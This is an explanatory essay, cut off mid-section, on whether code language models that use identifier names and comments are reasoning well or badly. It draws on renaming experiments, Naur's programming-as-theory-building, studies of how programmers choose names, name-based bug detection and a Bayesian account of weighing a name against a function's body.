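# Names and comments in code: whether language models that rely on them are flawed or rational

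## Names, comments and what a program does

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Other programmers read it to repair it, extend it or decide whether to trust it. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also read code to explain it, look for faults in it and rewrite it. When researchers test these models by changing the names in a program without changing what it does, the models' answers get worse. Some researchers take this as proof that the models do not understand programs. Others reply that names carry real information, that human programmers also use them, and that a good reader should use them.

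The dispute turns on a few terms. An identifier is a name that the programmer chooses for a variable, a parameter (a slot for an input), a function or a class (a template for objects that hold data and functions together). A comment is a note for human readers inside the program text. In the programming language Python it runs from a hash character to the end of the line, and according to Python's *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, the syntax ignores it. (There is one oddity: a comment in the first two lines can set the file's character encoding.)

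A program's behaviour is what it does when it runs, meaning its outputs and effects for each input. This may differ from its purpose, which is what someone meant it to do. A behaviour-preserving change, called a "semantics-preserving transformation" in the literature, edits the program's text without changing its behaviour. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that repair software, spells out the conditions. On every possible input, the old and new versions must return the same value or raise the same exception (Python's word for an error signal), and must have the same effects on the outside world. If one version halts, the other must too.

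Consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming, means replacing an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing. It usually preserves the program's behaviour.

### One function under three sets of names

Here is a short Python function that adds up a list of numbers.

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        total = total + number
    return total
```

The second version has neutral names, which are placeholders that give no hint of what the program does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use such placeholders in their experiments on how models read code.

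```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

The third has misleading names, meaningful words that suggest a behaviour the code does not have. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summing function named `compute_max`.

```python
def find_max(values):
    largest = 0
    for candidate in values:
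        largest = largest + candidate
    return largest
```

Given the list [1, 2, 3], all three functions return 6. The variable starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 3, then 6, whether it is named `total`, `var1` or `largest`. A function that found the maximum would return 3.

Careless renaming can change what even a five-line program does. Suppose a programmer renames `total` to `number`, forgetting that the loop already uses that name. The two variables become one, and the loop now doubles each number in turn, so the function returns twice the last one. On [1, 2, 3] it still returns 6, because twice 3 happens to equal the sum, but on [1, 2, 4] it returns 8 where the original returns 7. The definition includes the words "on every possible input" because of cases like this.

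Nobody can run a program on every input, so researchers use tests, structural comparisons or proofs to check that an edit preserves what the program does. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of edit, including renaming, to three Python projects with nearly 43,000 tests in total, and every test kept its outcome. They do not call that a proof, since tests cover only some inputs. Shen and colleagues compare the syntax trees that a parser builds from the two versions of a program and require them to be identical apart from the renamed identifiers. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) contains a computer-checked proof that renaming global variables, those visible throughout a program, leaves a C program's set of possible behaviours the same. That result holds only "up to renaming in the traces", because the formal record of a run can contain the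 variables' names, and those entries change.

### When a new name changes the program

In several situations a name does work for the machine, and then a new name can break something.

Keyword arguments are the most common case in Python. A caller may write `sum_list(numbers=[1, 2, 3])`, which passes the list by the parameter's name. If someone renames the parameter to `var0` without changing the call, the program stops with an error. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018) point out in *PEP 570*, a Python design document, that once callers do this, a library's author can no longer rename the parameter without breaking their programs. Their solution, which Python adopted in version 3.8, is to put a slash in the function's first line. With `def sum_list(numbers, /)`, callers can pass the list only by position, so the author can rename the parameter without breaking their calls.

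The same difficulty affects public interfaces in general, meaning the functions and classes that a library offers to other people's programs. Renaming one of these consistently requires editing every place where the name occurs, and a library's author cannot edit code that other people have written or will write.

Some programs use reflection, which means they inspect their own structure while running. Python's `locals()` returns the current local variables together with their names. If `sum_list` ended by returning `locals()`, its output would contain the word "total", and renaming the variable would change the output. Docstrings, the quoted descriptions that many Python programmers put at the top of a function, read like comments, but Python keeps them and a running program can look them up.

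Renaming a field can break other programs when data is serialised, which means written out in a form that a program can store or send. Serialised data often includes the field names as well as the values. An object with a field `total` might become the record `{"total": 6}`. If the field is renamed to `var1`, the record becomes `{"var1": 6}`, and another program that looks for "total" finds nothing.

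The last exception is names bound outside the snippet, where the reader cannot see their definitions. If `sum_list` ended with `return round_for_invoice(total)` and another file defined `round_for_invoice`, renaming the function only in the snippet would leave the call pointing to nothing, or to the wrong thing. Renaming it in both files would preserve the behaviour, but anyone who saw only the snippet would lose the only evidence of what the call does. Shen and colleagues call a snippet self-contained when it includes the definitions needed to interpret it. In their main experiments, they leave outside names unchanged. In a separate experiment, they insert a line that binds a new local name to the outside object, so the original name still appears once, away from the places where the code uses it.

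How much these exceptions matter depends on how much code is being considered. Mahmud and colleagues work on whole repositories, where callers may be anywhere, so their renaming tool skips any name it cannot show is safe to change. It leaves alone function names, parameters, loop variables and any variable assigned more than once. These rules exclude all four names in `sum_list`, because `sum_list` is a function name, `numbers` is a parameter, `number` is a loop variable, and `total` is assigned twice. If the same function is treated as a complete program with no callers, all four names can be replaced. Two experiments that report the effect of "renaming" may therefore have changed very different shares of the names.

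### The formal channel and the natural channel

The computer scientist Donald Knuth urged programmers to concentrate on explaining to human beings what they want a computer to do. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) starts from that remark and describes source code as having two audiences and two channels, algorithmic and explanatory. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) developed the distinction into a theory. It uses "dual channel" instead of the earlier word "bimodal" because both channels are present at once and are not alternate states of a single thing. *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) builds on that theory and uses the terms "formal" and "natural". The formal channel is the part of code that the machine acts on, and the natural channel consists of the names and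 comments addressed to human readers.

An identifier belongs to both channels. The machine must treat the `total` in the last line of `sum_list` as the same variable as the `total` in the second, but it doesn't use the English word. Consistent renaming replaces the word without changing which occurrences refer to the same variable. The exceptions above are cases where the word itself is part of the formal channel.

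Allamanis and colleagues report that identifiers, which are part of the natural channel, make up almost 70 per cent of the characters in code. Identifiers mostly save the reader work. Casalnuovo and colleagues compare reading a correct function name, `quicksort`, with stepping through the sorting algorithm by hand.

They also describe the difference between the two audiences using probability. Once the compiler and platform are fixed, a valid program has a single interpretation for the machine, with probability 1. A human reader seldom computes every statement, and instead guesses the intended meaning *m′* from the text *l*, which gives a distribution over possible readings, *p*(*m′* | *l*). Well-chosen names and familiar constructions raise the probability of the right reading, while odd ones lower it. Such features are cues, meaning that they make an answer more or less probable without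 settling it. Cues also occur outside the natural channel. For example, an experienced programmer who sees a variable start at zero and grow inside a loop will suspect a sum before reading any name.

The machine ignores the natural channel, so it does not check that names and comments match the code. A programmer can rewrite the body of a function and forget to change its name, and the program will still run. Casalnuovo and colleagues treat such mismatches as a strong sign of confusing or defective code, so although the `find_max` example is artificial, the problem it illustrates occurs in ordinary software.

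### What a code model learns and what the tests ask of it

A code language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of code, most of it written by people. The basic training task needs no human labelling because the original code contains the answers. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the main variants, in which models learn to continue code from left to right, fill in hidden pieces, or restore code that has been deliberately damaged. In all of them, the model receives names, comments and operators as a single sequence of text. A model that has seen many functions with names like `sum_list` can use either the name or the addition in the code to predict the other.

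The second prediction seems harder, judging by their own model, NatGen. They rewrote human code in unnatural but equivalent ways and trained the model to recover what the programmer had written. On held-out examples, it restored the original in 99 per cent of cases where they had inserted dead code (statements that never run), but in only 40 per cent where they had renamed variables. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nothing in the formal channel determines whether the programmer wrote `total` or `running_sum`.

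Most experiments on renaming use one of two tasks. In output prediction, the model has to state what a program returns for a given input without running it. Le and colleagues give the model a Python class and a test with the expected value blanked out, then tell it to simulate the program step by step and fill in the blank. In the running example, the model would have to replace the question marks in `find_max([1, 2, 3]) == ??`. The code shown determines the only right answer, 6.

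In summarisation, a model describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does or is for. Shen and colleagues request a single sentence, and their prompt includes a worked example that describes a sorting function as sorting a list in ascending order by bubble sort. "Adds up the numbers in a list" would be a fair summary of all three versions of the running example. Many summaries are acceptable, but the score depends on how closely the model's sentence matches a reference written by someone who could see the original names.

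### The two positions

Scores on both tasks fall after renaming, and researchers read the fall in opposite ways.

On one view, names should not matter to a reader who understands a program. If two functions are identical except that one is called `sum_list` and the other `find_max`, they return the same output for every input. If a reader given the same input answers 6 for one and 3 for the other, one answer is wrong, and only the name can have caused the difference. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) tests models by the rule that their output should not differ substantially between equivalent programs. Le and colleagues hold that a model that truly understands a program's intent would stay stable when the names change, and that a large drop in performance points to overreliance on surface cues.

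On the other view, a reader who ignores informative evidence reasons badly. Programmers choose names to tell readers what code does, and the names are accurate often enough that a reader who ignores them will make more mistakes across ordinary software. Working everything out from the operations is slow and error-prone for people, and it is impossible for a call like `round_for_invoice` when the function is defined in a file the reader doesn't have. The name still suggests that the call rounds an amount of money, and refusing to make that guess does not help the reader understand the program.

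## Understanding what a program does and what it is for

The view that names should not matter to a reader who understands a program rests on an argument with three premises.

1. Consistent renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged.
2. To understand a program is to know its behaviour.
3. Whoever knows something gives the same answer when only irrelevant features change.

If all three are true, a reader who answers questions about a program differently after someone replaces its names did not understand the program.

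The premise that renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged is the safest of the three. It needs exceptions for keyword arguments, reflection and other cases where a name affects how the program runs. Shen and colleagues distinguish a program's behaviour from the operations that produce it. Two sorting functions, for example, can have the same behaviour but work quite differently inside. Outside the exceptions, consistent renaming preserves both behaviour and operations, which is more than the argument requires. But it can still remove information that a reader had, and most of the problems with the other two premises stem from this.

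### Is knowing the behaviour enough?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur held that programmers mainly build a "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which activity in the world each part of the text corresponds to, and why each part is the way it is. When asked for a change, this programmer can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

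Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

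Naur concludes more generally that a programmer can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct when judged only by the program's text and external behaviour. Some extend the design naturally, while others are patches that aren't integrated into it. Someone who knows only the behaviour cannot tell them apart, but the difference determines how long the program stays usable.

His evidence is thin for so broad a thesis, consisting of two episodes that he either lived through or heard about from people who had. He also overstates his conclusion. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone, then allows that an attempt at revival would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original. Even the weaker claim damages the premise, because understanding a program includes knowing how it relates to affairs in the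 world, and the text may not reveal that.

In Naur's account, however, the second compiler group had all the names and comments, and these were not enough. If he is right, names and comments preserve only part of what the programmers knew.

Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993), who try to recover designs from old code, argue in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* that people understand a program when they can explain it in terms different in kind from the tokens of its source code. For example, saying that a program "reserves an airline seat" does more than restate the condition and function call involved. Readers can deduce some concepts, such as a search or a sort, from the steps of the algorithm. Other concepts, such as an airline seat or a military target, belong to the world outside the program, and no set of inference rules can derive them from operations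 on numbers with complete confidence. Readers identify these by plausible reasoning from names, comments, the grouping of statements and what they already know about the subject. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, who studied how over 100 programmers described short functions, count identifiers and comments as the two main sources of information about such concepts. When a function has no comments, as is common, they consider comprehension almost wholly dependent on the names.

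Rugaber's *Domain Analysis and Reverse Engineering* describes a thought experiment from Biggerstaff in which a reader tries to understand a program after someone has replaced every identifier with a random name and removed the comments and indentation. Rugaber expects this to be difficult if not impossible, because a program has a purpose, and that purpose depends on some part of the world that the program models.

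How hard it is to work out a program's purpose without its names depends on the program. Le and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the model identified the game and described how a player wins. Without them, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and increments neighbouring cells, but never mentioned a game. This description was accurate about the code's behaviour but missed its purpose, though a keen player might still have recognised the game from the neighbour counts. They also tried a function from a programming contest that turns a string into a palindrome by copying the smaller of each pair of mirrored letters into both positions. Renaming its variables made no difference to the summary. In a contest, the problem statement defines the purpose as a relation between inputs and outputs, so a reader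 who knows the function's behaviour already knows most of its purpose.

A defender of the argument can reply that "understand" covers several abilities and that only one of them is at issue. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design* supports this by criticising research on human programmers for treating code comprehension as a single thing when different studies test different parts of it. The defender can then restate the premise to say that understanding *what a program does* means knowing its behaviour. This is hard to dispute, but it limits the argument to output prediction and leaves out questions about what the program is for. Le and colleagues accept something close to this narrower version when they say they expect that, if models fully comprehended code, removing names should mainly hurt tasks that require inferring intent, such as summarisation, and leave the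 prediction of a program's execution largely intact.

### Does knowledge always show in the answers?

The remaining premise is that a person who knows something gives the same answer when only irrelevant features change. Suppose a mathematician reads a familiar proof in which someone has swapped the usual letters, so that *n* stands for a real number, *x* for an integer, and epsilon and delta have changed places. The proof is still valid, but the mathematician will read it more slowly and may make mistakes. Nobody would conclude from this that the mathematician does not understand it.

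Cognitive scientists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, the internal knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone observably does when using it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction to language models and traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance can fall short for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as haste, fatigue or a distracting layout.

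Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, provide an experimental version of the mathematician's trouble, with undergraduates and the spacing of equations. The students had to judge whether equations were true for all values of their letters. Some equations looked like this:

```text
a+b  *  c+d  =  c+d  *  a+b
```

The equation is false in general because multiplication comes before addition, so the left side is *a* + *bc* + *d* and the right side is *c* + *da* + *b*. The spacing suggests the grouping (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) instead, which would make the two sides equal. Spacing has no meaning in algebra, and students were reminded of the order of operations and received immediate feedback on each answer. They had no time limit, but were told to work quickly without losing accuracy. When the order of operations affected the answer, students were right 93.7 per cent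 of the time if the spacing agreed with the rule, and their accuracy was 38.7 percentage points lower if it conflicted. When the order made no difference, the gap was 2 points. Of the 44 students analysed, 43 did better with helpful spacing on equations where the order mattered.

These students knew the rule. The researchers had excluded anyone who scored below 60 per cent on normally spaced equations, and the rest applied the rule well when the layout did not conflict with it. An irrelevant feature still changed their answers, so the premise is false as stated. The size of the effect is less certain. Closser, Botelho and Chan report in *Exploring the Impact of Symbol Spacing and Problem Sequencing on Arithmetic Performance* that other researchers have largely replicated the effect in children and college students, but that they found no effect of spacing on overall accuracy in their own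 online experiment with 174 undergraduates.

The spacing in equations is a fairly close parallel to names in code. People who write equations by hand tend to leave less space around multiplications than around additions, so in ordinary algebra the spacing usually agrees with the order of operations, much as a function's name usually agrees with its body. A student who relies on the spacing rarely makes mistakes because of it unless an experimenter reverses it.

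The premise can be repaired by saying that whoever knows something *can* give the same answer, with enough care. A changed answer is then evidence of missing knowledge, but not proof. However, "it was only performance" could then excuse any failure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* raises the problem of telling whether a difference between people and machines reflects a deep difference in capacity or is superficial. Two checks would help with code. The first is whether the wrong answers disappear when the reader has room to work step by step. Le and colleagues instruct their models to do that in output prediction, which weakens the excuse in their case. The second is whether the reader handles the same operations correctly when the names are accurate or neutral, as the students handled the order of operations under normal spacing. Even a reader who passes both checks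 may be a poor one to rely on, just as a student who knows the order of operations but misjudges oddly spaced equations is a poor person to ask whether such equations are true.

### Three functions that test the argument

So far, "irrelevant" has meant irrelevant to the program's behaviour. Something irrelevant in that sense can still be relevant to the reader's question, as three small pieces of code show.

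```python
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 1
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division. For the input 4, the remainder is 0, which does not equal 1, so the function returns `False`. A reader asked for the output should give that answer whatever the function is called. But whether the function has a bug should depend on its name. With this name, it almost certainly does, since it returns `True` only for odd numbers. If it is called `func0`, there is no reason to suspect a bug, and if it is called `is_odd`, it is correct.

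Even here, the fault could be in the name rather than the body. If every caller uses `is_even` to pick out odd numbers, the body may do what everyone wants, and the right fix is to rename the function. Someone with a theory of the program, in Naur's sense, would know whether to change the name or the body.

In the next case, `sum_list` ends with `return round_for_invoice(total)`, and `round_for_invoice` is defined in another file. Given [1, 2, 3], this code passes 6 to `round_for_invoice`, but the snippet doesn't show what that function does with it. It might round to two decimal places, to the nearest five cents or up to a whole unit of currency, and it might also write a record to a database. Here the reader lacks part of the *behaviour*, so the argument fails even when it is restricted to behaviour. Shen and colleagues allow that a model may use the name and its surroundings as evidence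 about the missing part, but point out that the snippet alone does not establish what the outside function does. They say such snippets are common in data sets including CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions paired with descriptions, which supplies the examples for three of their four main tasks.

In the last example nothing is missing from the behaviour.

```python
def tax_due(price, tax_rate):
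    return price * tax_rate
```

A function that computes tax from a price and a rate returns 20 for a price of 80 and a rate of 0.25. With neutral names, it still multiplies two numbers, but the product could just as well be the area of a floor or the distance a train travels. A reader could know the output for every input and still not know that the function has anything to do with tax. In Rugaber's larger example, a program that works out income tax performs simple arithmetic on a few inputs, but a programmer who has to adapt it to a change in the law needs extensive knowledge of the law and the economy.

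The missing knowledge matters as soon as someone wants to change the program. Suppose a new rule exempts the first 50 of every price. A reader who sees the original names knows to subtract the 50 from `price`, but one who sees only `var0` and `var1` can't tell which to subtract it from, because multiplication treats its two factors alike.

Accurate names can also leave out information needed to tell whether a function serves its purpose. If the price of 80 already includes the tax, the tax is 16, because 64 plus a quarter of 64 is 80. The function still returns 20, which is then wrong for its purpose. Nothing in the function, including its names, shows whether the prices its callers pass in already include tax.

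### Why no method recovers all behaviour

Equating understanding with knowledge of behaviour raises a further difficulty, even for a reader who has every file. No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. *Undecidability of Program Properties*, a set of lecture notes by Machiry, gives a short proof, which goes like this in Python.

```python
def first(n):
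    return 1

def second(n):
    task()
    return 1
```

Here `task()` stands for any computation that prints nothing and cannot crash. If it finishes, both functions return 1 for every input, so they behave alike. If it runs forever, `second` never returns. A method that could always decide whether two programs behave alike could therefore decide whether any such computation finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If a checker could do this, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes a program's text as input and checks whether that program finishes when given its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the checker reports that it does, and stops if the checker reports that it doesn't. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore finishes exactly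 when the checker reports that it won't. This contradicts the assumption that the checker is always correct, so no such checker can exist.

The limit extends beyond comparing two programs. *Rice's Theorem*, a course page from East Carolina University, states that no method can correctly answer, for all programs, any yes-or-no question that depends only on behaviour and has different answers for different programs. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it correctly recognises prime numbers.

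If understanding a program meant being able to work out its behaviour on every input, no person or language model could understand every program, with or without names. A name can help a reader guess what a program does when they can't prove it.

This theorem rules out any single method that works for *all* programs, but particular programs can be easy to analyze. Comparing syntax trees is enough to show that `sum_list` and its neutrally named copy behave alike. A reader can also, in principle, predict the output of any run that finishes by following its steps to the end. The theorem therefore doesn't excuse a reader who answers 3 when a summing function called `find_max` is given [1, 2, 3] and returns 6.

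### Questions that the code settles and questions that it leaves open

How much of the original argument holds depends on the question the reader is asked. The code *settles* a question if the answer is the same in every situation consistent with the code shown (treating its names as mere labels), the rules of the programming language, and any input given with the question. It leaves the question *open* if two such situations give different answers.

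A question about a program is open if the same code fits two situations in which the answer differs. The value that `round_for_invoice` returns is open because the function could be defined in two different ways. The purpose of the multiplication is open because a shop could be using it to work out tax, or a builder to work out floor area. Whether `is_even` has a bug is also open, since the programmer may have wanted to detect even numbers or odd ones. The output of `is_even(4)` is not open, because it is the same in every situation that fits the code.

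Code can settle a question that is very hard to answer. If the full text of `task()` is on the page, the code settles whether `second(5)` ever returns, though perhaps nobody can work out the answer. One function can raise both settled and open questions. Output prediction on self-contained code involves settled questions. Summarisation usually involves both kinds, since the code settles whether a function "multiplies two numbers" but not whether it "works out the tax on a sale".

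If a reader gives different answers to a settled question before and after the names in a program are changed, at least one answer is wrong. The repaired premise about knowledge applies, and it is fair to ask why the reader made the mistake. If the question is open, both answers may be reasonable, because the reader had different evidence each time.

In one test that uses this distinction, Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as a list or a whole number. They kept only the 317 variables whose type follows from the code nearby, without knowledge of other files or outside libraries, and removed annotations and comments that would have given the type away. A variable that starts as an empty list and only gains items is a list whether it is named `prices`, `var0` or `count`.

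## How much weight a rational reader should give to names

The code of `find_max` determines what the function returns, but someone who sees the call `find_max(prices)` in a long file hasn't worked through that code and may never need to. For this reader, the name is evidence about what the function does. How much weight the name deserves depends on how reliably programmers' names fit their code and on what else the reader knows.

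### Why names predict behaviour at all

Allamanis and colleagues ask why statistics about names and formatting should be useful if neither affects what a program does. They answer with the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that writing code is a form of human communication, so large collections of code should contain statistical patterns like those of ordinary language, and software tools can exploit them. Programmers also prefer to write and read code in familiar forms, which are easier to understand and maintain.

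Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, provided the first evidence. They argued that programming languages are complex and flexible in theory, but that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. To test this they used n-gram models, which guess each token (a word or symbol of the code) from the few tokens before it by counting how often the same sequence occurred in other code. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, most programmers continue with `;i++)`. The researchers measured how much unseen text surprised such a model on average, a quantity known as cross-entropy:

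```text
H = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2) + … + log₂ p(token n)]
```

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. Two bits of surprise correspond to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and eight bits to a choice among 256. With the best models, English text had a little under 8 bits of surprise per token, while some of the ten Java projects had less than 2.

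Part of that difference comes from Java's strict grammar, with its compulsory brackets and semicolons, but grammar can't explain all of it. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project, it always did worse on the other projects than on unseen parts of its own. The projects shared a grammar, but each had its own vocabulary and habits.

This supports trust in names only indirectly. The experiment removed comments and counted sequences of tokens, without checking whether any function's name matched its body. Programmers who all misused a word in the same way would also produce predictable text. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025) summarises more directly relevant work by Høst and Østvold, who grouped methods (functions that belong to a class) by the phrases in their names and modelled what the methods in each group do. They then used this approach to find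 faulty names.

### How often names are right

Names supply a lot of evidence, whatever its quality. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) report in *How Developers Choose Names* that identifiers make up about a third of the tokens in large open-source projects. They also ran naming experiments with 334 students and professional developers. In the main experiment, participants read descriptions of programming problems, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and proposed names for the variables and functions a solution would need. Many descriptions were in Hebrew so that participants could not copy English words from them.

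The researchers then estimated the chance that two developers would choose the same name by squaring each name's share of the answers and adding the squares. Across 47 cases, the median was only 6.9 per cent, with a range from 2.5 to 64.6 per cent. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) also found a low chance of agreement when they showed people actual code with meaningless variable names and asked for better ones.

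A reader already has the name and only needs to work out what it stands for, so names can be good evidence even when programmers choose different ones for the same thing. One programmer might call a maximum function `find_max` and another `get_largest`, but the difference does no harm as long as hardly anyone uses either name for a sum. When Feitelson and colleagues gave participants names to interpret, the participants mostly agreed on what they meant. Of 100 people, 98 said that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` sorts a list of files.

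The participants agreed less about details. When shown `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 thought it calculates the amount due and 36 thought it transfers the money. Another question, which the researchers designed to be ambiguous, asked for the result of `add([1,2,3],[4,5,6])`. Of 110 answers, 78 gave [5, 7, 9] and 23 gave a single list of six numbers. A name can therefore be good evidence that a function adds something but poor evidence of what it returns.

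Since participants saw no function bodies, their agreement shows only that people share expectations about names, not that code meets them. In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) catalogued 17 kinds of mismatch between names, comments and code. They ran a detector on open-source Java and C++ projects containing nearly 130,000 methods and found that mismatch rates varied widely with the kind of name.

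| What the method's name suggests | What the code does instead | Share of such methods |
|---|---|---|
| It returns a result ("get") | Returns nothing | 0.5% of 17,065 |
| It answers yes or no ("is") | Returns a wider range of values | 7% of 3,307 |
| It sets a value ("set") | Also returns something | 11% of 5,855 |
| It checks something ("validate") | Doesn't report the outcome | 69% of 896 |

The detector found only 26 methods, or 0.02 per cent, whose name and return type had opposite meanings, as when a method called `disable` returns an "enable state". These counts are rough, because on average only 72 per cent of the detector's reports were correct in an earlier check. The catalogue also does not cover cases like a `find_max` that returns a number, as its name suggests, but the wrong one.

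The most useful figure for that case comes from a manual check in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers compared the names and bodies of 383 Java methods, drawn at random from about 1.3 million in 430 well-maintained projects, and judged that 366 of the names (95.6 per cent) fitted.

This figure may be too low for software in general, because the researchers sampled from methods that had gone unchanged for some time and had already set aside names that developers later corrected. But they also counted a name as a mismatch unless it conveyed the body's full meaning, so `getAddress` failed for a method that returned a destination address. A reader who relied on that name would miss a detail but hardly be deceived. Names as false as `find_max` on a summing function are probably much rarer than 4 in 100 in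 code of this quality.

### Bugs that only the names reveal

If names are usually right, a name that doesn't fit its surroundings is a warning. *Detecting Argument Selection Defects* (Rice, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2017) describes an error from Google's code in which a programmer called the function `getUser(companyId, userId)` as `getUser(userId, companyId)`. Both values were text strings, so the compiler accepted the call. The program then looked for a user under the company's identifier and reported that no such user existed.

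Most readers can see this mistake when the two lines are side by side. With neutral names, the definition would be `func0(var0, var1)` and the call `func0(var1, var0)`, and nobody could tell whether the programmer meant to reverse the arguments.

Google's checker measures how much the name of each value in a call differs from the name of the slot that receives it, according to the Error Prone documentation page *Class ArgumentSelectionDefectChecker*. If another order would match better, the programmer may have put the values in the wrong order. Rice and colleagues tried the method on about 210 million lines of Java. At a strict setting, it found 459 real defects and raised 78 false alarms, so 85 per cent of its warnings were right. A looser setting found 2,060 real defects but raised 1,207 false alarms, which lowered the share to 63 per cent. Such errors are rare, and Google's programmers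 had fixed them in only about one in 1.5 million revisions. But developers had marked 7 of the 11 bug reports linked to those fixes as high priority.

Comparing spellings fails when programmers use different words for the same thing. In *DeepBugs*, Pradel and Sen (2018) trained a neural network that treats `length` and `count` as similar because they occur in similar surroundings. They then trained bug detectors on existing JavaScript, which they assumed was mostly correct, and on faulty versions they made by swapping arguments or changing operators. They inspected 150 of the detectors' warnings about other code, and 102 (68 per cent) pointed to real bugs or code quality problems.

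Pradel and Sen point out that most bug-finding tools largely ignore names. A tool that ignores names gives the same report on a program whether its names are meaningful or arbitrary, which is the stability that critics of language models ask for. But it also misses errors that a human reader would find obvious. In these errors, the code does something other than what it was meant to do, and the names are often the only sign of what it was meant to do.

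*Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) tested a similar checker on 417 million lines of C and C++ and found that many false alarms came from swaps that programmers had made deliberately. For example, a function that rotates an image may correctly pass the height where another function expects the width. CLion, a programming editor from JetBrains, has its own check, which is on by default but gives no warning if the names include words such as "swap" or "reverse", according to *CLion 2026.1 Help*. A name containing one of these words explains why the other names seem out of order.

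### Weighing the name against the body

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a name with other evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. If two explanations are possible, the reader starts with the odds between them and multiplies by how much more likely the new evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

```text
new odds for "maximum" = old odds for "maximum"
                         × (chance of the evidence if "maximum")
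                         ÷ (chance of the evidence if "sum")
```

Suppose a reader sees the summing function called `find_max` and considers only two possibilities, that it finds the maximum or that it adds up the numbers. Assume, for illustration, that the name is accurate 95 per cent of the time, which is close to the share Wang and colleagues found for method names in general, and that the function adds up the numbers the other 5 per cent of the time. From the name alone, the odds are 19 to 1 that the function finds the maximum.

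The reader now skims the body and notices what looks like an addition inside the loop. This favours "sum", but a function that finds a maximum may also contain an addition, for example to keep count of its position in the list. Suppose the reader is 10 times as likely to see this if the function computes a sum than if it finds a maximum. The odds in favour of "maximum" then fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1. A reader who stops here and answers "maximum" is wrong about this function but has chosen the more probable answer on the evidence so far.

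Next the reader traces the code carefully with the list [1, 2, 3] and gets 6. A maximum function could give that result only if the reader made a mistake, so let this evidence favour "sum" by 1,000 to 1. The trace covers everything the reader noticed in the skim, so the 1,000 replaces the earlier 10 instead of multiplying it. Dividing 1,000 by 19 gives odds of about 53 to 1 for "sum".

| What the reader has examined | Odds | Probability of the likelier answer |
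|---|---|---|
| The name only | 19 to 1 for "maximum" | 95% |
| The name and a skim of the body | 1.9 to 1 for "maximum" | 66% |
| The name and a careful trace | 53 to 1 for "sum" | 98% |

The name's influence shrinks as the evidence from the body gets stronger. If the trace favoured "sum" by a million to one, the odds would be over 50,000 to 1, and few people would care whether they were 50,000 or a million. In the limit, a reader who has fully worked out the body has no uncertainty left for the name to reduce:

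```text
P(behaviour | body, name) = P(behaviour | body)
```

At that point the name adds nothing about behaviour. It can still be informative about purpose, as the name `is_even` was.

The calculation assumes that the reader judges the body independently of the name. Someone who has read `find_max` may glance at `largest + candidate` and see a comparison because they expect one. If they then count that impression as further support for "maximum", they have used the name twice, which is not valid under Bayes' rule. Arnaoudova and colleagues mention a related tendency, anchoring, in which people find it hard to move away from their first interpretation.

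The same arithmetic explains why a faint suspicion that a name is wrong is usually mistaken. Wang and colleagues tested five programs that look for mismatched method names. When half the names in the test were mismatches, between 53 and 56 per cent of the names that each program flagged were wrong. The researchers then used a more realistic mixture, with one known mismatch for every 531 other names, and the share fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. It fell because there were far more good names to flag by mistake, not because the programs had become worse at recognising bad ones. The true share is probably higher, since a hand check found that about 4 per cent of the supposedly good names did not fit, but most of the flagged names would still be good.

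### When tracing is worth the effort

A reader who always traced every function would make fewer mistakes about behaviour, but would also get very little done. The sensible rule is to trace when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of tracing:

```text
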